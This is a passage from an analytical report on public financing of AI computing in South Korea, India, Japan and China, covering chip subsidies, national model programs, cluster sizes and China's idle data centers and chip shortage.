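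A default is unlikely as long as Hyundai and Kia need the chips and can pay the rent. But financially strong tenants may not need public credit. Commercial lenders led by KB Kookmin Bank are arranging about 10.7 trillion won of loans for a project in which Brookfield will buy chips and supply computing to Naver (*KB Kookmin Bank to lead $9.45 bil. AI infrastructure financing* (Park, 2026)). The 12.6 trillion won project is five times the size of the national computing center.

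For the fund's riskier investments, the public portion will take losses before private investors do, according to the Financial Services Commission's *High-tech Industry Investment Worth KRW50 Trillion-plus Planned for Five Years* (2026). This policy, the opposite of the old buy-back clause, should attract more private money, but it also creates moral hazard.

### Chips for the national model teams

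Some of the state's chips go to companies competing to build South Korea's national AI models. The contest began in June 2025 with five teams, and its goal is a model that performs at least 95 percent as well as the world's leading ones (Nam, 2026, *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint*). In August 2026, the ministry kept LG AI Research, SK Telecom and the startup Upstage in the contest. It gave each about 1,000 Blackwell-generation Nvidia B200 chips and plans to pick two finalists in early 2027 (Seoul Shinmun, 2026, *‘국가대표 AI’ LG·SKT·업스테이지 3파전 압축… 모티프 ‘탈락’*).

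The ministry values this support at 40 billion won ($30 million) per team for six months (안 (2026), in *'국가대표 AI' 3개팀 GPU 지원에 1200억…정부 "모델 고도화 뒷받침"*), which comes to about $6.85 per chip-hour. It reassigned 2,232 of the teams' chips that had gone unused before August to companies and researchers.

A thousand B200s are equivalent to about 2,500 H100s. In six months at 40 percent of peak speed, they could carry out about 3 × 10²⁵ operations, which is somewhat more than it took to train GPT-4 but only 6 percent of what it took to train Grok 4.

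The government seems to have recognized the problem. It plans to start a separate 4.7 trillion won ($3.5 billion) frontier AI program in March 2027 (Lee (2026), in *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project*). That budget appears to combine three items in the 2027 budget proposal: the 3.85 trillion won for Vera Rubin chips, 800 billion won for data and 25 billion won for training specialists. The program would start with 7,000 chips the state already has and 8,000 rented ones (장 (2026), in *과기정통부, 내년 AI 예산 85% 증액…9.4조 투입해 모델·산업·국민 AI 키운다*).

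It is unclear who would use them. By late September, the ministry had not decided whether to create a joint company for the frontier program, and it was reviewing the final stage of the existing contest. Critics of this year's purchases complain that the money mostly goes to foreign chipmakers and a few large Korean companies. Supporters reply that no Korean company can afford frontier training alone.

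### India's subsidy on the hourly price

Under the IndiaAI Mission, private cloud companies buy the chips and offer them to approved users through a government portal at a reduced hourly price. The portal had 34,381 chips from 14 companies in July 2025, according to The Morung Express' *IndiaAI Mission*, and 38,231 by March 2026 (Lokmat Times (2026)). In November 2026, the government website Digital India still listed "more than 38 thousand", although the government had said in February that the next phase of its strategy was more computing.

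Some of these chips may not have been ready to use when the government first counted them. By June 2025, the companies had installed about 17,300 of the 34,333 that the mission had approved (Outlook Business' *Over 17,000 GPUs successfully installed Under Govt’s IndiaAI Mission*).

Users pay an average of about ₹65 ($0.75) per chip per hour. The companies' bids had averaged ₹115.85, less than half of a world price of about ₹259 for comparable computing (Outlook Business' *AI Compute In India To Cost Less Than Half Of Global Rates*). If the average bid has not changed, the state pays the remaining ₹51 or so, which is 44 percent of the bid price. If all 38,231 chips ran all year, this subsidy would cost about ₹17 billion ($200 million).

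This approach limits the state's risk. If the government pays only for the hours people use, the cloud companies bear the cost of idle chips and the loss when newer chips make theirs obsolete. Chinese cities' computing vouchers also subsidize users rather than hardware. In South Korea, by contrast, the government pays for its chips in full even if they are idle half the time.

India's subsidy on each hour of computing gives a cloud company little to borrow against, because the company doesn't know how many hours users will book. It therefore has good reason to buy a few thousand chips rather than a hundred thousand. The EU's gigafactory contracts, by contrast, promise the owner a fixed amount of business over five years.

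Government bodies run 78 of the 190 projects that the mission had approved by March 2026, and startups and other small firms run 46. Project counts are a poor guide to who uses the most computing, since training a model takes far more of it than most research does. The heaviest users are probably the 12 teams that the mission chose to build Indian AI models. The Press Information Bureau's list of these teams includes the startup Sarvam AI and BharatGen, a group led by the technology institute IIT Bombay.

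### The largest clusters and models

Parameter counts are only a rough guide to how much computing a model needed. LG's K-EXAONE 2.0, for example, has 750 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them at a time (서 (2026), in *750B 초거대부터 최대 처리 토큰 수 100만개까지…'독파모 4강' 스펙 비교*). The table compares the 1.1 million H100 equivalents that Epoch AI projected for Colossus 2 with the largest known cluster that each country has helped or will help fund.

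| | Largest cluster | H100 equivalents | Size compared with Colossus 2 | Largest known model from a supported developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | SoftBank's system of about 4,000 Blackwell chips (July 2025) | 10,000 | 1% | SoftBank, about 460 billion parameters |
| South Korea | Hyundai's planned 20,000 chips, if it links them all | 50,000 | 5% | LG, 750 billion parameters |
| India | 4,096 H100s allotted to Sarvam AI in 2025 | 4,096 | 0.4% | Sarvam AI, 105 billion parameters |

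The Hyundai estimate assumes Blackwell chips, which is consistent with the price of about 110 million won per chip. It is unclear how much of the SoftBank and LG models' training ran on subsidized chips.

Japan may now have a larger machine, but not a very large one. If METI's grant covered a third of Sakura's costs, the whole project would cost about $970 million. At the price per chip estimated for the original Solstice, that would buy 40,000 H100 equivalents, or 4 percent of Colossus 2's capacity. Sakura would have got fewer chips in 2024, when computing cost more.

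South Korea's frontier program would bring the largest increase. Its 10,000 Vera Rubin chips would equal about 62,500 H100s if the improvement over Blackwell is as large as Nvidia's figures for Solstice imply. In 100 days, they could carry out about 4.3 × 10²⁶ operations, slightly fewer than it took to train Grok 4. But if the computing used to train leading models keeps growing fivefold a year, such a run finishing at the end of 2027 would be less than 2 percent as large as the largest.

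## State finance for AI computing in China

China supports AI computing through state telecom companies, state banks, investment funds and local subsidies, but it has spread the money over hundreds of data centers. The state probably supplied about half of the country's AI investment in 2025. Its share appears to have fallen in 2026, when private companies more than doubled their spending. Huawei's data center in Horinger, one of China's largest AI sites, has about 7 percent of the computing power of the largest American site. That gap is due more to a shortage of advanced chips than to a shortage of money.

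### Where the money comes from

| Channel | Amount and date | Who receives it | Who bears the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Eastern Data, Western Computing" | 43.5 billion yuan ($6 billion) of direct investment by June 2024, some of it private | Data centers at eight regional hubs | Owners and lenders, many of them state-owned |
| State telecom companies | Roughly 28–128 billion yuan ($4–18 billion) in 2025, including some special government bonds | Their own data centers | The companies, and so mainly the state |
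| Bank of China | At least 1 trillion yuan ($137 billion) over five years, announced in January 2025 | Companies across the AI supply chain | The borrowers' owners first, then the bank |
| National AI investment fund | About 60 billion yuan ($8 billion), January 2025 | AI companies, in exchange for shares | The fund, together with other shareholders |
| Computing vouchers | No national total; Shanghai announced 600 million yuan ($84 million) in July 2025 | Companies that rent computing | Data center owners, for chips nobody rents |
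| Electricity discounts | Up to half the power bill, from November 2025 | Data centers that use Chinese chips | Owners and lenders; the state loses the discount |

The Chinese government launched Eastern Data, Western Computing in February 2022 to move data processing from the crowded east to inland regions with cheap land and plentiful renewable energy. *More Than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025) reports that central government funds and very long-term treasury bonds help pay for the national data network. Officials say the direct investment led to more than 200 billion yuan ($28 billion) in total spending. That is less than the $35.8 billion that Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) gives as the cost of a single American site.

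Cheap power is a weak reason to move an AI data center. In *“Eastern Data, Western Compute” is Fake*, Irene and Nick cite an estimate that electricity makes up only about 5 percent of the three-year cost of a 400-megawatt facility. They also point out that only four of the program's eight hubs are remote, while the others surround large cities such as Beijing and Shanghai.

The three state telecom companies, China Mobile, China Telecom and China Unicom, are among the program's largest investors. State carriers own about 8 GW of China's more than 24 GW of data center capacity, or a third, according to *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026). Much of that probably predates the AI boom. But in March 2026 one of the three planned to put more than 35 percent of its capital spending that year into computing, as Ning reports in *China's Big Three Telcos Shift Spending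 Focus to Computing Power*.

Bank of China's plan is the largest in the table, but it covers the whole AI supply chain, and the bank has not said how much will go to data centers. The national AI fund is small by comparison. Even if it spent everything on training clusters, it would get about 0.2 GW at Epoch AI's price. According to China Banking News' *How China plans to fund its quest for AI dominance*, the central government is also setting up a much larger fund for advanced technology in general, which should attract almost 1 trillion yuan of regional and private capital.

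Chinese cities introduced computing vouchers in 2023. Like India's hourly subsidy, they lower the price for users, so a city pays nothing for idle chips. The Strategist's *Abundant electricity isn't enough* notes that Beijing and Shanghai offer better terms than cities in western China, which draws customers away from the regions the national plan is meant to help.

The electricity discount compensates data centers for using less efficient Chinese chips. Huawei's chips at Horinger need about 2.5 times as much power as Nvidia's chips at Colossus 2 for the same computing. If both sites paid the same price before the discount, Horinger's bill for that computing would still be about a quarter higher after a 50 percent discount. The discount is small next to the cost of the cluster. If Horinger's servers ran at full power all year at an illustrative undiscounted price of 0.4 yuan per kilowatt-hour,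 a 50 percent discount would save about 300 million yuan ($44 million), or 0.7 percent of what the site cost to build.

In return, the state gets data centers that its own companies control, customers for Chinese chipmakers and some investment in poorer provinces.

### The 2 trillion yuan plan

In June 2026 Bloomberg reported that China was drafting a five-year plan to spend about 2 trillion yuan ($295 billion) on a national network of AI data centers. State telecom companies would operate most of the network, and Chinese suppliers would provide at least 80 percent of the core technology, according to *China drafts a $295bn AI data-centre plan to shut out Nvidia* (Constantin, 2026).

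Trivium China (2026) traced the number to a January 2025 press conference, where officials projected that building the country's data infrastructure would "drive" about 2 trillion yuan of total investment over five years. That total is a forecast of public and private spending and does not commit the government to any amount. It averages about $60 billion a year, less than a tenth of what the largest American companies planned to spend in 2026.

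A plan reported in September 2026 would quadruple China's AI computing capacity by 2030 (China Money Network, *China's Ambitious Plan to Quadruple AI Computing Capacity by 2030*, 2026). That requires growth of 32 to 41 percent a year, depending on the starting year, far slower than the growth of the world's largest single site, which doubles every seven months.

### The state's share of spending

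Nobody publishes a reliable figure for the state's share of AI capital spending in China. In the most useful estimate, Bank of America expected total spending of 600–700 billion yuan in 2025, with up to 400 billion from government and up to 172 billion from the large internet companies. The rest would come mainly from telecom companies and special government bonds (Fintech News Hong Kong's *China's AI Capex to Hit 700 Billion Yuan in 2025* (2025)).

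Moody's puts total capital spending by China's leading technology companies much higher, at about $65 billion (464 billion yuan) in 2025. Caixin Global (2026) reports that Moody's expects $140–165 billion a year in 2026 and 2027. The next table combines these estimates in different ways, with the 2 trillion yuan plan's average of 400 billion yuan a year standing in for state spending in 2026.

| Year and method | State spending, billion yuan | Total, billion yuan | State's share |
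|---|---|---|---|
| 2025, Bank of America, government only | 400 | 600–700 | 57–67% |
| 2025, Bank of America, everything except internet companies | 428–528 | 600–700 | 71–75% |
| 2025, Bank of America for government, Moody's for companies | 400 | 864 | 46% |
| 2026, the 2 trillion yuan plan for the state, Moody's for companies | 400 | 1,349–1,519 | 26–30% |

The best guess for the state's share of AI investment in China seems to be about half for 2025 and between a quarter and a third for 2026, though both estimates could easily be wrong by 20 percentage points. Bank of America's figure of 400 billion yuan is a maximum, forecast in mid-year. Moody's counts all capital spending, including some unrelated to AI. Researchers at Renmin University expected the technology giants and the three telecom companies to invest 490 billion yuan in AI in 2025, while Bank of America's figures leave only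 about 200–300 billion for the same companies.

State ownership of banks makes public and private spending even harder to separate. If a state bank lends Alibaba money for a data center, all these estimates count the spending as private, although the state would share the loss if Alibaba defaulted. Local governments also reduce private companies' costs with land, tax breaks and faster approvals, according to Crowdfund Insider's *Chinese Tech Giants Ramp Up AI Spending But Trail US Peers*.

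The evidence that the state's share fell is stronger than the evidence for either percentage. Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu spent $20 billion on capital investment in the second quarter of 2026, more than double the amount a year earlier. That total, from Everlyn and colleagues, excludes ByteDance, the largest spender. There is no sign that public spending grew as fast.

### Idle data centers

Local governments, state-backed companies and property investors launched more than 500 AI data centers in 2023 and 2024. More than 150 were operating by early 2025, but up to 80 percent of the new computing capacity was unused, according to EMARKETER's *From boom to bust*, which cites MIT Technology Review. Experts had already warned in October 2024 of a glut (Che 2024, *Tech war*).

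Other figures are less extreme, partly because they measure different things. Hanso reports that a Beijing industry association found customers had filled 34 to 41 percent of the racks in three western clusters. Filled racks can also sit idle. A state newspaper described one western center where less than half of the racks held servers and those servers were busy less than 30 percent of the time, so the center was using under 15 percent of its planned capacity.

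Officials who wanted investment in their provinces subsidized the construction of computing centers without checking whether there was demand for them. Many centers were designed for training models, but demand shifted toward running finished models for users, which works better close to large cities (AIwire (2025)). Long-distance connections are also expensive. A one-gigabit-per-second line costs about 160,000 yuan ($22,000) a month, and for some computing tasks the connection accounts for 75 percent of the total cost.

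Distance should matter less for training, because nobody is waiting for an instant answer. But a frontier training run needs tens of thousands of similar chips in one place, and the idle capacity is scattered over many sites with incompatible hardware. China can therefore have empty data centers and a shortage of AI computing at the same time, as Everlyn and colleagues found.

Beijing responded by making new projects harder to start. President Xi Jinping asked local leaders, "Do all provinces in the country have to develop industries in these directions?" The government repeated an earlier target for data centers to use at least 60 percent of their capacity, and it ruled out new large centers in cities where existing ones use less than 50 percent. Officials also began checking whether projects had purchase contracts, and planned a national platform for the three telecom companies to sell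 spare computing (Tom's Hardware). In Zhongwei, one of the western clusters, builders now get their reward only after finding customers and installing the equipment.

The last of these changes addresses the cause most directly, because a subsidy that depends on customers gives no one a reason to build an empty data center. The national platform will be harder to get working because it has to connect centers with different chips and software. It also can't make old servers suitable for training.

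Local governments probably bear much of the loss. Guizhou province, once the model for the western program, is heavily in debt and has not made a profit on its data centers, according to The Strategist.

### Horinger and the shortage of chips

Huawei's site in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, is in one of the program's ten official clusters. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) uses satellite images of the cooling equipment to estimate how much power the buildings could supply to computers, and Huawei's chip sales to estimate which chips were inside. It finds only two other Chinese sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger.

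| | Horinger | Colossus 2 | Colossus 2 relative to Horinger |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 equivalents | 81,000 | 1,112,000 | 13.7 times |
| Power for computing equipment | 170 megawatts | 946 megawatts | 5.6 times |
| Estimated cost | $6.4 billion | $35.8 billion | 5.6 times |
| H100 equivalents per megawatt | 476 | 1,175 | 2.5 times |

The estimate for Horinger has a 90 percent range of 36,000 to 141,000 H100 equivalents, but even the top of that range is 13 percent of Colossus 2's computing capacity.

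Part of the gap comes from chip quality, since Colossus 2 gets 2.5 times as much computing from each megawatt. The remaining factor of 5.6 is a difference in size, which could result from a lack of either chips or money. Chip sales help show which is more likely. China would need about 1.5 million Ascend 910Cs, the main chip at Horinger, to match Colossus 2, but Huawei had sold only 907,000 by the end of March 2026. Putting all of those in one place would have produced about 690,000 H100 equivalents, or 62 percent of Colossus 2.

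At Horinger's cost per unit of computing, the same cluster would cost $88 billion. That is more than half of what Moody's expects China's leading technology companies to invest in 2026, but less than a third of the 2 trillion yuan plan. A determined government could find the money, but it could not have bought the chips from Huawei at any price.

The $88 billion figure is rough because Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) appears to apply the American price of about $38 billion per gigawatt to the Chinese site, even though data centers cost less to build in China. A lower true cost would strengthen the conclusion that chips are the tighter limit.

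More public money for data centers would do little about China's shortage of AI chips. SMIC, which makes Huawei's chips, was already running its most advanced stable production process at over 93 percent of capacity, according to Tom's Hardware. Huawei also lacks high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much as Huawei in 2026 and will still have 11 times as much in 2028. Subsidies for new data centers may even make matters worse by spreading scarce chips over more sites.

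Capital would matter more if China could import chips freely. The Council on Foreign Relations argues that three million of Nvidia's H200 chips would let China build some of the world's largest AI data centers. An H200 has about the same peak performance as an H100, so at Colossus 2's cost per H100 equivalent, clusters with three million H200s would cost about $97 billion. That is a large sum for Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu, which all spent more cash than their operations brought in during the second quarter of 2026.

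Horinger could still train a large model. A single developer using the whole site at 40 percent of its peak speed could repeat Grok 4's training run in about three months. A leading run at the end of 2026 would probably be about ten times larger than Grok 4's. Huawei plans one more AI building at Horinger, which Epoch AI expects to open in early 2028 and bring the site to 141,000 H100 equivalents. By then Colossus 2 will have 1.8 million or more.

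China could get a much bigger cluster by concentrating the chips it already has, an option Berg and Ho considered for the United States. But Horinger had only about 11 percent of the 910C chips Huawei had sold, and the published plans spread computing over many regions, unlike the single Chinese AI project that some American advocates of a "Manhattan Project" expect.

### Where the leading developers train

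The best-documented developers mostly use privately owned chips, although their buildings, power and loans may have public support.

- **Alibaba** announced in February 2025 that it would spend 380 billion yuan ($53 billion) on computing and AI infrastructure over three years. It has its own cloud business and presumably trains there. Because it now spends more than it earns, some of the money may come from state banks.
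- **DeepSeek** is building its own data center in Inner Mongolia for at least 160,000 of Huawei's newer Ascend 950DT chips, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026). Judging by Epoch AI's projection for Horinger's next building, these would equal about 78,000 H100s. It is unclear who is financing the site.
- **ByteDance** occupies about a fifth of China's data center capacity and rents nearly all of it. Some of its landlords could be state telecom companies.
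- **Moonshot**, which makes the Kimi models, has not made public where it trains. It stopped accepting new subscribers after launching Kimi K3 because it was short of computing.

Hanso writes that the state program supports DeepSeek's training, but his evidence is a notice from the city of Wuhu that DeepSeek's model was available there. Running a finished model takes far fewer linked chips than training one, so the notice does not show that DeepSeek trained anything in Wuhu.

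The delivery company Meituan says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese chips, though outside analysts have questioned whether that is technically plausible (Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*). Either a state telecom company or a private one could build a cluster of that size, and it is unclear who owns the one Meituan used. Chinese companies also rent hundreds of thousands of AI chips from Western cloud providers, so some of their largest training runs may take place on machines that the Chinese state did not help finance.
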